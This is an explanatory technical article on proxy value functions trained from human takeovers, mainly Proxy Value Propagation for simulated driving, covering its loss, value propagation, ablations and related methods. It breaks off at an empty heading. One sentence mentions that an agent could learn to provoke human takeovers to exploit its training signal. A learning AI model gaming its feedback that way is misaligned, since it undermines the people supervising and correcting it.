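# Learned proxy value functions for human intent: how they are trained from human takeovers, and whether they track what people want

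## What is a proxy value function, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A proxy value function is a neural network that scores how good an action is in a given situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, such a network estimates how much reward an action will bring in the long run. A proxy value function is trained without a reward, using a person who watches the machine practise and takes the controls when it does something they dislike. Training raises the score of the person's action and lowers the score of the action the machine was about to take. The machine then picks the action with the highest score.

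The clearest version of the idea is Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which Peng, Mo and colleagues tested on simulated driving and small grid worlds in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025; first presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023). PVP is meant to address two older problems. People are bad at writing down what they want as a reward, and a machine that only copies a person tends to make mistakes in situations the person never encountered.

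### States, actions and values

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the terms. It put a learning algorithm in charge of a small electric two-seater on a 250-metre stretch of road, with a safety driver ready to grab the wheel.

The *state* is the information the car's computer has at a given moment, here the picture from one forward-facing camera plus the current speed and steering angle. An *action* is a steering angle and a target speed. The *policy* is the rule that turns each state into an action. A *reward* is a number for a single step. Kendall and colleagues used forward speed as the reward and ended the run when the driver took over, so the rewards of a run added up to the distance covered before the takeover. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. Kendall and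 colleagues set it to 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the discounted sum of rewards to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. This is where foresight comes in. Drifting towards the verge costs nothing in the current step, but its Q-value should be low, because the driver will end the run a second or two later. Reinforcement learning finds such values with the Bellman update:

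$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here *r* is the reward for the step, *s′* is the state the car ends up in, and the last term is the value of the best action available there. The estimate for the current step moves towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Over many repetitions, the effect of a takeover spreads back from the step where it happened to the steps that led there. The difference between the two sides is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and TD learning trains a network to shrink it.

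A car's steering wheel can turn to infinitely many angles, so the computer can't score them all and pick the best. Many systems therefore use two networks, a *critic* that estimates Q-values and an *actor* that outputs an action. Training adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic scores higher. In the basic arrangement, these scores are the actor's only training signal, so errors in them lead to driving mistakes.

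### Why a written reward misses things

All of this assumes that somebody has chosen *r* well. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked whether researchers had done so. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, examined ten closely, and were able to calculate the total reward of two imaginary trips for nine of those. In one trip, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total, though presumably everyone would prefer the parked car.

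The other two reward functions did little better on a harder test, which measured how often a car could crash before it earned less reward than a car that never set off. Under all nine, a car could crash at least as often as a drunk American teenager, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, without falling below that threshold.

MetaDrive, a driving simulator that Peng and colleagues used in their experiments, comes with a hand-written reward: one point per metre of progress, a small bonus for speed, ten points for arriving, minus five for leaving the road, and a term for collisions. Each term looks sensible by itself, and a learner that could always reach the destination would score highest by doing so. But no learner can do that for most of its training, and perhaps not afterwards either, and until it can, the reward may favour driving off the road over staying parked. A car that covers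 100 metres and then runs off the road collects about 95 points before the speed bonus, while a parked car collects none.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy crash penalty can teach an agent that still drives badly to stop driving altogether, but they argue that designers should handle this with a temporary adjustment and not change the definition of the task. They also found that 13 of the 19 publications rewarded following rules of thumb about good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of achieving good outcomes. Such rules are sometimes wrong, and an optimiser follows them anyway. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still lists reward design among the neglected parts of autonomous driving research.

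Kendall and colleagues' reward avoids most of this by relying on the driver's judgement. But they acknowledge that a car rewarded only for distance travelled without interruption may learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain.

### Why copying drifts

Instead of using a reward, a person can show the machine what to do. In *behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, a person drives, the computer records pairs of states and actions, and a network learns to predict the action from the state.

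The weakness of cloning is that the recording covers only the states the driver visited. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recording has almost no examples of what to do with two wheels on the verge. When the cloned policy makes a small steering error, the car ends up slightly further out than the driver ever was. The policy has no training data for that position, so its next error is likely to be larger, and the one after that larger again. Researchers call this mismatch between the recorded states and the states the policy reaches *covariate shift*. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues note in *Learning from Interventions* that, in theory, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length of the task.

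Peng and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train a policy on 30,000 recorded steps of human driving in MetaDrive. The human reached the destination 97 per cent of the time in those recordings, but the policy reached it 7.3 per cent of the time in testing. The test roads were new to the policy, so drift may not explain the whole gap.

One remedy is DAgger, a 2011 algorithm in which the machine drives and an expert labels each state it visits with the right action, so that the data cover the machine's own mistakes. This labelling is a lot of work for a human. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a 30-second robot task controlled 20 times a second would need 600 labels per attempt. Labelling in real time is not much easier, because people steer by feeling how the car responds, and they steer worse when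 their wheel movements have no effect or take effect only now and then.

### What a takeover adds

A safety driver already produces a better kind of data without being asked. When the driver grabs the wheel, the computer can log the moment of the takeover, what the driver did next (the *human action*), and what the policy would have done then (the *overridden action*). Kendall and colleagues used only the moment of the takeover, which they treated as the end of a run. The methods that lead up to PVP differ mostly in how they treat the overridden action.

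In HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, the person alone decides when to take over and when to hand back control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a real car weaving between simulated parked vehicles. The expert took control by turning the wheel and returned it by pressing a button. The method added the human's actions during takeovers to the training set and trained the policy to imitate them. It did not use the actions the human overrode or anything the car did well by itself.

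Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning also uses the timing of takeovers. It treats the car's early driving as good enough, because the driver let it continue, and the last stretch before a takeover as bad. During the takeover, the human's action must score better than every alternative, including the action it overrode. The method imposes these conditions as constraints on a learned action-value function, so it already trains a value estimate without rewards. However, each constraint applies to a single step, and no Bellman update carries value back to the previous step.

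Mandlekar and colleagues returned to cloning with Intervention Weighted Regression, tested on a simulated robot arm. The method clones equal-sized batches of human and robot steps, so that the rarer human corrections carry more weight and the robot's ordinary behaviour stays roughly the same. On a coffee-making task with three operators, it reached 87.5 per cent success against 69.6 for HG-DAgger, which suggests that discarding the robot's steps had hurt HG-DAgger's performance. But nothing in the method pushes the policy away from the action the human overrode, and the policy is even trained to copy the robot's steps just before a takeover.

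HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), the direct forerunner of PVP, introduced the phrase "proxy value function". In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) train a Q-network to raise the value of the human action and lower that of the overridden one, then spread those values to other steps with a Bellman update that omits the reward. They also penalize the agent separately for triggering takeovers, because otherwise it could learn to provoke them.

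PVP keeps the pairing but gives the two values fixed targets, one positive and one negative, and drops the separate cost. On their project page, Peng and colleagues present it as a fix for problems they had seen in HACO, whose agents steered jerkily and forgot rare but important lessons. Over about five years, researchers went from discarding the overridden action to using it as half of the training signal.

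### Wanting, doing and storing

Suppose the safety driver steers left to give a cyclist more room. This involves three things that are easy to confuse.

The driver's *intent* is presumably to arrive without hurting anybody, and perhaps also without frightening a cyclist. The driver's action is a particular turn of the wheel at a particular moment, maybe half a second late or sharper than necessary. The *proxy* is the set of weights the network stores to turn sensor readings and a steering command into a score.

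A driver's actions don't always serve the driver's own wishes, for example when the driver is tired. Even when the driver judges an action perfectly, the network can learn the wrong thing from it, because the person and the policy don't see the same scene. In Kelly and colleagues' notation, the human expert has the full state and the policy has only an observation of it. If the driver brakes for a ball rolling out between parked cars and the sensors miss the ball, training can only attach the low score for carrying on to what the sensors did detect, such as the parked cars or the speed.

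The literature does not always distinguish a person's intent from the actions used to train the proxy value function. Peng and colleagues write that proxy values encode human intents, although they fit the network to a log of human and overridden actions. Li and colleagues are more guarded and say that the function captures the expert's ranking of actions, which "implicitly reflects" intentions. Peng and colleagues do make the distinction in an appendix, where they define a true indicator of whether an action violates the person's intention and specify that the learning algorithm is never given it.

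Peng and colleagues connect the log to the intention with a premise from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles for building AI systems, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." Peng and colleagues use the third principle to argue that a system can do without a reward. They reason that if people's behaviour shows what they want, the system may as well learn from that behaviour directly.

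The PVP paper leaves out Russell's second principle, that the machine should start out uncertain about what people want. Its network returns a single score for each action and doesn't represent how uncertain it should be about the wishes behind that score, though Russell considers this uncertainty a large part of what makes such a machine safe. The third principle also supports less than the paper uses it to support. Even if all evidence about a driver's wishes comes through the driver's behaviour, that evidence may never be enough to settle what the wishes are, and there are proofs that it isn't enough without further assumptions about how people choose.

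## How is a takeover turned into value labels?

What PVP learns about a driver's wishes depends on which moments enter its log of driving and which numbers the algorithm attaches to them.

### What the computer records

In the driving experiments, the policy drives until the supervisor presses a button. On a steering wheel, this is the gear shifter, according to the instructions from metadriverse, the GitHub account that hosts PVP's code. While the supervisor holds the button, their steering and acceleration control the car. The policy keeps running in the background, and the computer also records what the policy would have done at each step.

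Peng and colleagues told participants to take over whenever the car seemed to be in danger, broke a traffic rule or drove in a way they wouldn't. They also advised participants to do all the driving in the first one or two episodes, so the log contains human driving from before the policy could make any mistakes.

PVP stores data in two buffers. The *human buffer* holds the steps from takeovers, each with the state *s*, the overridden action *a*ₙ (n for "novice"), the human action *a*ₕ and the next state *s′*. The *novice buffer* holds the steps where the policy drove without intervention, each with the state, the policy's action and the next state. Neither buffer contains rewards. PVP labels only the entries in the human buffer, giving +1 to the human action and −1 to the overridden one. The steps in the novice buffer get their values from later steps through TD learning.

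The simulators MetaDrive and CARLA run at ten steps a second, so a three-second takeover produces 30 pairs of labels. The −1 in each pair goes to the action the policy would have taken next. The person never saw that action, so the label doesn't mean that they considered and rejected it. Peng and colleagues display the policy's next action only in the grid worlds, where the person can approve or replace it before anything moves. Driving leaves no time for that, so the driver reacts to what the car has already done. At the start of a takeover, the action the driver reacted to and the one labeled −1 are probably similar, since little changes in a tenth of a second. Two seconds later, the policy is choosing actions for a position that the person steered the car into.

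The steering that alarmed the driver happened a few steps before the button press, and it sits in the novice buffer without a label. Li and colleagues ran into this delay when they built HACO, and worried that a late takeover could penalise the policy for an action that was already correcting the mistake. They therefore made HACO's separate takeover cost depend on the angle between the policy's action and the person's, treated as vectors. The cost was close to zero if the policy had begun to steer and accelerate much like the person. PVP has no such adjustment, so the overridden action gets −1 whether it is the opposite of the human action or nearly the same.

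### The label loss

A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are, and training changes the network's weights to reduce it. PVP's label loss is

$$J^{\text{PV}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_n,a_h)}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s,a_h) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q_\theta(s,a_n) + 1\big)^2\Big]\, I(s,a_n)$$

*Q*_θ(*s*, *a*) is the score that a critic with weights θ gives to action *a* in state *s*, and 𝔼 is an average over entries drawn from the human buffer. *I*(*s*, *a*ₙ) is 1 if the person was in control and 0 otherwise, so it is 1 for everything in that buffer. The first square measures how far the human action's score is from +1, and the second measures how far the overridden action's score is from −1. PV stands for "proxy value".

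Suppose that the critic has learned nothing useful yet and gives both actions a score of 0.2. The loss is

$$(0.2 - 1)^2 + (0.2 + 1)^2 = 0.64 + 1.44 = 2.08$$

To reduce it, gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each score and moves the score a little way downhill. The slope is 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6 for the human action and 2 × (0.2 + 1) = 2.4 for the overridden one. With a step size of 0.1, the scores become

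$$Q(s,a_h) = 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36, \qquad Q(s,a_n) = 0.2 - 0.24 = -0.04$$

The loss falls to about 1.33. The overridden action's score moved further because it started further from its target. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the target, so ten steps in total would bring the scores to about 0.91 and −0.87.

This example treats the scores as two separate numbers that training can change independently. One network produces both, so changing its weights also changes the scores of other actions and other states. Peng and colleagues use a much smaller step size, 0.0001, and average over many entries at a time. The two inputs have the same state and differ only in the action, so if the person steers 0.30 to the left and the policy proposed 0.28, the network has to fit a drop from +1 to −1 across that small difference. If the two actions are identical, it can't fit both labels,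 and the loss is smallest when the score is 0.

The same thing happens when a person behaves inconsistently. If someone turns left once and right another time, in states that give the policy the same input, and the policy proposed the other direction each time, each turn gets one +1 label and one −1 label. The best fit is then 0 for both, so the critic learns no preference. This may be why metadriverse advises people to demonstrate the grid-world task the same way every time. The advice gives the example of always walking counterclockwise around the room until reaching the door. The policy there has no memory and receives only a seven-by-seven patch of the grid, so its input doesn't show why a person might turn left one time and right another.

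### From scores to steering

The labels train the critic, but the actor does the driving. For driving tasks, PVP modifies an existing algorithm called TD3. As OpenAI's *Twin Delayed DDPG* explains, TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates when it computes targets, which helps to keep scores from becoming too optimistic. It trains the actor simply to maximise the first critic's score:

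$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_s\big[Q_\theta(s, \mu_\phi(s))\big]$$

Here μ_φ(*s*) is the action that an actor with weights φ chooses in state *s*. The grid worlds have only a few possible actions, so PVP needs no actor and picks the action with the highest score.

PVP trains the actor only to follow the slope of the critic's scores, so the human action does not appear in the actor's objective. Suppose the policy goes straight where the person steered 0.3 to the left. Behavioural cloning would correct it directly towards 0.3. In PVP, the labels fix the score at two points, −1 for going straight and +1 for steering 0.3 left, and the network fills in the rest. If the scores followed a straight line through those points, steering 0.6 left would score +3, and the actor would learn to steer more sharply than the person did.

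A real network can fit a curve, but nothing in the label loss makes its scores peak at the human action. If the car swerves, the person will presumably take over again. The proposals to swerve are then labeled −1, and the network has to fit a curve that scores them lower. This is a good reason to collect the labels while the policy is learning instead of beforehand.

### The link to conservative Q-learning

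Multiplying out the squares in the label loss gives

$$(Q_h - 1)^2 + (Q_n + 1)^2 = 2(Q_n - Q_h) + Q_h^2 + Q_n^2 + 2$$

where *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₙ are short for the scores of the human and the overridden action. The constant 2 has no effect on training. The term 2(*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₕ) becomes smaller as the human action pulls ahead, so it pushes the two scores apart. The squares *Q*ₕ² and *Q*ₙ² grow as the scores move away from zero in either direction, so they hold the scores back. The two forces balance at +1 and −1.

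The part that pushes the scores apart comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL). Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) designed it in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* for machines that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions out. If the critic wrongly gives a high score to an action that isn't in the recordings, the policy will choose that action, and no new data will correct the error. CQL adds a term to the usual TD loss that lowers the scores of actions the policy favours and raises the scores of actions in the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if this term has enough weight, the policy's estimated value is on average no higher than its true value.

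In PVP, the overridden action corresponds to the action the policy favours, and the human action to the action in the data. But the proof doesn't apply to PVP, because it concerns true values, which don't exist without rewards. With no true value to compare against, a PVP score of 0.8 can't be an underestimate or an overestimate.

The missing reward is also why the scores need a separate limit. In CQL, the real rewards in the TD loss limit how large the scores can get. Without rewards, the TD loss only pulls an action's score towards γ times the best score in the next state. If a set of scores satisfies this rule, so does the same set multiplied by a thousand.

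Consider a rough calculation for a 30-step takeover with γ at 0.99, as in Peng and colleagues' experiments. It assumes that the TD loss and the label loss have equal weight, that the human action always scores best, and that the state after the takeover is worth 0. With only the term that pushes the scores apart, each human action's score settles at 1 plus 0.99 times the next one's. The last step then scores 1 and the first about 26, and in a much longer takeover the first could approach 100. With the squares included, each human action's score settles halfway between 1 and 0.99 times the next one's, so none can exceed 1.

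The overridden action's score is even less constrained. The car never carried out that action, so there is no next state to compare it with and no TD loss on it. If the loss contains only the pushing term, the score can keep falling for as long as training continues.

HACO used the pushing term without the squares. Large scores aren't necessarily a problem, because the actor only has to find the highest one. But Peng and colleagues found that under plain CQL, the scores of the executed actions and the policy's proposals became hard to tell apart. They also argue that without a limit, training keeps reinforcing the most extreme things people do. People who drive with a gamepad tend to push the stick as far as it goes, and an agent that HACO trained from gamepad takeovers never reached its destination in testing. HACO also differs from PVP in other ways, so this failure doesn't prove that the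 missing squares were the cause.

Peng and colleagues call PVP's scores "bounded", which is a little strong. The squared terms in the label loss apply only to the two labelled actions in each entry, and they pull those scores towards ±1 without preventing them from going beyond it. The swerve that scored +3 would not add to the label loss until somebody labelled it.

### Removing one part at a time

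Peng and colleagues tested their design choices in CARLA, with a person at a steering wheel and a bird's-eye image as the policy's input. Each row of the table shows PVP with one feature changed. A success is a test drive that reaches the destination without human help.

| Version | Steps driven by the human | Share of route completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PVP | 6,600 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
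| No equal sampling from the buffers | 2,800 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| No novice buffer | 4,200 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Stochastic policy | 12,300 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain CQL instead of the ±1 labels | 8,000 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

*Equal sampling* means that half of every training batch comes from the human buffer and half from the novice buffer, regardless of how many steps each holds. In the full PVP run, the person took over for 6,600 of the 24,000 steps. Sampling uniformly from all the steps at the end of that run would have put about 35 human steps in a batch of 128, instead of 64, and that share would shrink as takeovers became rarer.

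Without equal sampling, short lessons are learned worst. Peng and colleagues give the example of pulling away at the start of a drive. This takes a moment to demonstrate, so its few steps are rarely sampled from among thousands of steps of ordinary driving. In the run without equal sampling, the policy sometimes failed to pull away even after several demonstrations. However, the person also drove less than half as many steps in that run as in the full PVP run, so the policy had fewer labels to learn from, in addition to being trained on them less often.

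A *stochastic policy* picks its action partly at random, which normally helps a learner to explore. PVP removes the randomness mainly to help the human supervisor. Participants said that the stochastic car oscillated and that it was hard to respond when it suddenly headed for the side of the road. They drove 12,300 steps in that run, nearly twice as many as with full PVP, but despite the extra labels the result was the worst in the table. The randomness could have harmed the learning directly, or it could have led to worse demonstrations, since people may demonstrate less well when they are tired from correcting an erratic car. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the stochastic version also used a different base algorithm. When Peng and colleagues removed the randomness from HACO, its success rate fell from 0.40 to 0.20, so a predictable policy isn't enough.

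The plain CQL result is the most relevant to the label loss. The success rate was only 0.27, even though the person supplied more steps than in the full PVP run. This fits the argument that scores without a reward need a limit.

These comparisons are rough. Peng and colleagues give the spread across repeated runs only for full PVP (±0.08), and they report the best version of each policy saved during training. The success rates in the other rows are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 test drives each. If so, the stochastic policy and plain CQL differ by a single drive. The drop from 0.73 to around 0.3 or below is large enough to take seriously, but the results don't reliably rank the four weaker versions.

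### Ranking the actions instead

The labels for a "proxy value function" can also come from sources other than takeovers. *UniIntervene* (2026), which describes a robot-learning system with automated interventions, uses the phrase for a network trained on labels that measure progress. In a successful attempt, the label is about 0.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. Every step of a failed attempt gets 0. These labels need someone or something to judge whether the attempt succeeded, while PVP's labels need only a person willing to take the controls.

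ICoPro, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), is a closer alternative to PVP that keeps the human corrections but drops the fixed targets. A person looks at short recordings of the machine's behaviour, picks a moment where it went wrong and names a better action. The machine doesn't carry out that action, so this is a correction after the fact rather than a takeover. ICoPro also uses a hand-written reward, which Jiang and colleagues call a "proxy reward" because they expect it to be flawed.

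The method first collects corrections, then trains the critic on them alone, and finally trains it on rewards and corrections together. For the corrections it uses a *margin loss*:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_L)}\Big[\max_a\big(Q(s,a) + \ell(a_L,a)\big) - Q(s,a_L)\Big]$$

Here *a*_L is the action the person named, and ℓ is 0 for that action and 0.05 for every other. The loss is zero once the person's action scores at least 0.05 higher than every alternative. If the person's action and one alternative both start at 0.2 and the rest score lower, the loss is 0.05, and moving the two scores to 0.225 and 0.175 removes it. Scores of 40.05 and 40 would also give zero loss, because the loss depends only on the gap, while the rewards determine the general level of the scores.

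Jiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on seven Atari video games, using trained game-playing programs in place of human labellers. Two of their baselines isolate the difference fairly well, since both learned from the same hand-written rewards and had the same budget of corrections, but one used a margin loss and the other PVP's ±1 targets. With the larger budget, the margin loss did better on all seven games. In Boxing, for example, it scored 41.7 points, against 13.4 for the ±1 targets. With the smaller budget, it did better on six games.

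They blame the fixed targets, which could clash with rewards. For example, if the ordinary actions in some state are each worth 5 points of future reward, a label of +1 on the corrected action pulls its score below theirs, making the better action look worse.

This explanation doesn't apply to PVP as Peng and colleagues designed it, because it has no rewards for the ±1 targets to clash with. Jiang and colleagues also tested the targets without rewards, and they did worse than a baseline trained only on corrections with the margin loss, in all seven games and with both budgets. But the conditions were very different from PVP's. Corrections covered at most 1 per cent of the steps, compared with more than a quarter in the CARLA run, and nobody steered the machine out of trouble. The margin loss as Jiang and colleagues write it also needs a finite list of actions to compare, which a steering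 wheel doesn't provide.

ICoPro gives some evidence that corrections can teach an agent something people want that the reward leaves out. In the submarine game Seaquest, the rewards did not properly credit rescuing divers. With fewer than 500 corrections from real people, ICoPro produced an agent that rescued 3.2 divers per game on average, compared with 1.9 for the program used as the simulated labeller.

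The margin loss also complicates the case for PVP's targets. Peng and colleagues found that targets of ±1 worked better than a loss that pushes values apart without limit, but they did not test a margin loss, which also has a limit. A margin loss makes the human action score higher than the others without making any score high. PVP has no rewards to determine how high the scores should be, so it relies on the +1 target, which TD learning propagates back to unlabelled steps.

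## How does value reach states that no person labelled?

In PVP's CARLA run, the policy drove 17,400 of the 24,000 steps itself, and none of those steps has a label. Peng and colleagues use TD learning to score them, with the usual TD loss minus the reward:

$$J^{\text{TD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\hat\theta}(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *a* is the action the car took, whether the policy or the person chose it, and *s′* is the state it led to. The weights θ̂ belong to the *target network*, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, which keeps the targets steady. The average covers both buffers, and PVP adds this loss to the label loss.

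### Zero reward, non-zero values

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value that the Bellman update passes back comes from rewards. The loss above has no reward term. It only penalizes the difference between an action's score and γ times the best score in the next state, so it is 0 when every score is 0. Without labels, training would shrink all scores to 0. For example, if the highest score anywhere is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, no score can exceed 0.495 after one round of updates or about 0.490 after two, and this limit keeps falling toward 0.

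The labels prevent this collapse by keeping the scores of human actions near +1. The TD loss passes those scores back to earlier steps, reducing them by 1 per cent at each step.

A simplified calculation, which is not in the PVP paper, shows where the scores settle. Assume that a table stores a separate score for every action in every state, that the two losses have equal weight, that the state after the end of a drive is worth 0, and that actions nobody has tried stay at 0. As in the 30-step example, a human action settles halfway between +1, the target from its label, and γ*M*, the target from the TD loss, where *M* is the best score in the next state:

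$$Q = \frac{1 + \gamma M}{2}$$

Take a long takeover that lasts until the end of the drive. At the last step *M* is 0, so the human action scores 0.5. One step earlier it scores (1 + 0.99 × 0.5)/2, or about 0.75, and the steps before that score 0.87, 0.93 and 0.96. Far enough from the end, neighbouring steps have almost the same score, so *Q* = (1 + γ*Q*)/2, which gives

$$Q = \frac{1}{2-\gamma} = \frac{1}{1.01} \approx 0.99$$

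The steps before the takeover have no label, so each scores exactly 0.99 times the best score in the next state.

| Action | Score it settles at |
|---|---|
| Human action at the last step of the drive | 0.50 |
| Human action early in a long takeover | 0.99 |
| Unaided action one step before the takeover | 0.98 |
| Unaided action ten steps before | 0.90 |
| Unaided action 100 steps before | 0.36 |
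| Overridden action, never carried out | −1 |
| Unaided action with no labelled state later in the drive | 0 |

Weighting the TD loss and the label loss equally matters little. If the TD loss had half the weight of the label loss, the human action would score 0.67 at the last step and 0.995 early in a long takeover.

In this table, the −1 labels don't spread. The TD loss uses the value of the best action in the next state, and in a labelled state the best action is the human's. A −1 therefore steers the policy away from one action in one state, but not from the actions that lead to that state.

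The values that spread to unlabelled states favour actions that lead back to familiar situations. Suppose the car has two wheels on the verge, and one action leads in five steps to a state the person has demonstrated, while another takes ten. The first scores 0.94 and the second 0.90, so the policy picks the first. The person doesn't need to take over again, because the score depends on the state and the action, not on who is driving. This should help with the drift that spoils behavioural cloning. It also means that value propagates back to the mistake that caused the takeover.

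According to the last row of the table, even if the car drives perfectly from the last labelled state to its destination, every step on the way scores 0, the same as if it had driven badly and nobody had objected. This is because PVP has no reward for arriving.

### How a neural network differs from the table

Training a network on one state also changes its scores for similar states, so a label can affect states that no sequence of steps connects to it. A well-driven stretch of road will probably score above 0 if it resembles a stretch where the person drove. This generalization can also give a high score to an action nobody has tried, and the TD loss may then spread that error to earlier states.

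For driving, PVP builds on TD3, which uses the next action its actor would choose instead of searching for the best one. Early in training, the actor may still choose the action that the person overrode. PVP then does pass back a score near −1, until the actor chooses a different action.

The table also assumes unlimited training. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the target network is a slowly updated copy of the critic. Each update closes 0.5 per cent of the gap between them, so halving the gap takes about 140 updates. Value has to pass through this copy again for every step it moves back, except where the network generalises. The MetaDrive run had about 40,000 training updates, so each unaided step was used about 80 times on average, and steps recorded late were used less. When training stops, scores far from any label may still be far from the values they would eventually reach.

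### Silence is not a label

Peng and colleagues write that the steps in the novice buffer are "aligned with human preferences", since the person could have intervened and didn't. But the loss doesn't represent this approval. The target for an unaided action depends only on the state the car reached next, so it would be the same whether the supervisor was pleased with the driving or wasn't watching.

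Not intervening can still affect an action's value indirectly. Suppose the person overrides an action once and lets it pass another time in the same state. The action now has a −1 label and, if the next state has a high value, a TD target of about 0.98. With equal weights, the action's learned value settles near 0, so letting it pass once cancels most of the effect of the override.

Some evidence suggests that treating silence as approval would be a mistake anyway. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, and used a separately trained value function to score the robot's actions. The actions people interrupted scored about as well as the ones they let pass, but takeovers tended to follow several steps in which the robot had stopped making progress or gone backwards. If drivers behave similarly, the last unaided steps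 before a takeover include some that the driver already disliked.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn this idea into labels. They used 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm that picked up and placed objects. One version of their method assumes that the situation gets steadily worse before a takeover, so it trains a value function to score each step in that period higher than the next. In the table above, scores instead rise from 0.90 to 0.98 over the last ten steps.

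Comparing only neighbouring steps worked better than comparing any two steps before the takeover. With the best forecasting setting, the value function trained on neighbouring steps predicted the time left until the takeover with an average error of 0.94 seconds, against 1.14 seconds for the one trained on all pairs. So a takeover may be better evidence that things just got worse than of how all the steps before it rank against each other. But Wang and Fitzgerald used the value functions only to predict takeovers and infer the person's goal, not to train a robot.

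### What happens without the spreading

Peng and colleagues tested the TD loss by switching it off in MetaDrive, with a person at the keyboard. The success rate on new roads fell from 0.857 to 0.220. The person drove almost as much as in the full version, 13,500 steps compared with 14,600, so a shortage of labels can't explain much of the drop.

The average total reward, which mostly measures distance covered, fell by less than a third, from 354 to 252. The policy trained without TD learning could evidently drive a good part of the route but seldom finished it. This is roughly what one would expect if it had learned from the labels how to handle only some situations. Without the TD loss, the critic gets no training on the steps the policy drove unaided, so its scores there are extrapolated from the takeovers.

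The second test is the CARLA run without the novice buffer, in which success fell from 0.73 to 0.33. TD learning could still carry value back along the steps the person drove, but no longer through the policy's own driving. This test is harder to interpret, because the person also drove about a third fewer steps than in the full version, and removing the buffer took the unaided states out of the actor's training data as well as the critic's.

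Peng and colleagues attribute the result to the novice buffer, which they say contains information about both human preferences and how the environment responds to actions. The calculation above supports the claim about the environment better than the claim about preferences. An unaided step records which state follows from which action, and the critic needs only that to connect the step to a label further on, so the result doesn't require the person to have approved of anything.

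Both tests point the same way, and the drops are large, though with no spread across repeated runs their exact sizes are uncertain.

### Copying a correction forwards

TD learning can only pass value along steps the car took. If the supervisor steers away from a parked van, the car never reaches the states just in front of the van, so neither buffer contains them, even though the policy most needs guidance there.

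Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with predictions. In their method, PPL, the screen shows where the car would go over the next ten steps, or one second, if it kept repeating its current action. The person looks at this path and decides whether to take over. At each step of a takeover, the computer does the following:

1. It records the human action *a*ₕ and the action *a*ₙ that the policy would have taken.
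2. It predicts the next *L* states the car would pass through if it kept repeating *a*ₙ.
3. It stores the comparison "*a*ₕ is better than *a*ₙ" for the current state and for each predicted state.

When *L* is 4, every step the person drives produces five comparisons. In the example, the person's turn to the left becomes the preferred action in four imagined positions closer to the van.

PPL has no critic and therefore no proxy value function. It trains the policy π_θ directly, where π_θ(*a* | *s*) is the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s* (strictly a probability density, for steering). The loss has two parts:

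$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde s,a_h,a_n)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_h \mid \tilde s)}{\pi_\theta(a_n \mid \tilde s)}\Big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_h)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s)\big]$$

The first part averages over the stored comparisons, where *s̃* is a current or predicted state. σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that Cai and colleagues set to 0.1. If both actions are equally likely under the policy, this part is about 0.69. If the human action is 100 times as likely as the other, it falls to about 0.49. The second part is ordinary behavioural cloning on the states where the person drove.

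Cai and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together in MetaDrive, with a trained program as the supervisor. The success rate was 0.42 with cloning alone, 0.04 with comparisons alone, and 0.81 with both. The comparison part rewards widening the gap between the two actions no matter how wide it already is, so it seems to need cloning to keep the policy near sensible driving, much as PVP's scores need the ±1 targets.

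Another version trained the policy to imitate the copied human actions in the predicted states. It reached only 0.36, worse than cloning without any predictions. The person's turn to the left is probably not the right action half a second later, when the van is closer and the car needs to turn more sharply. But it is still likely to be better than driving straight on, and the comparison depends only on which of the two actions is better.

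### How far ahead to copy

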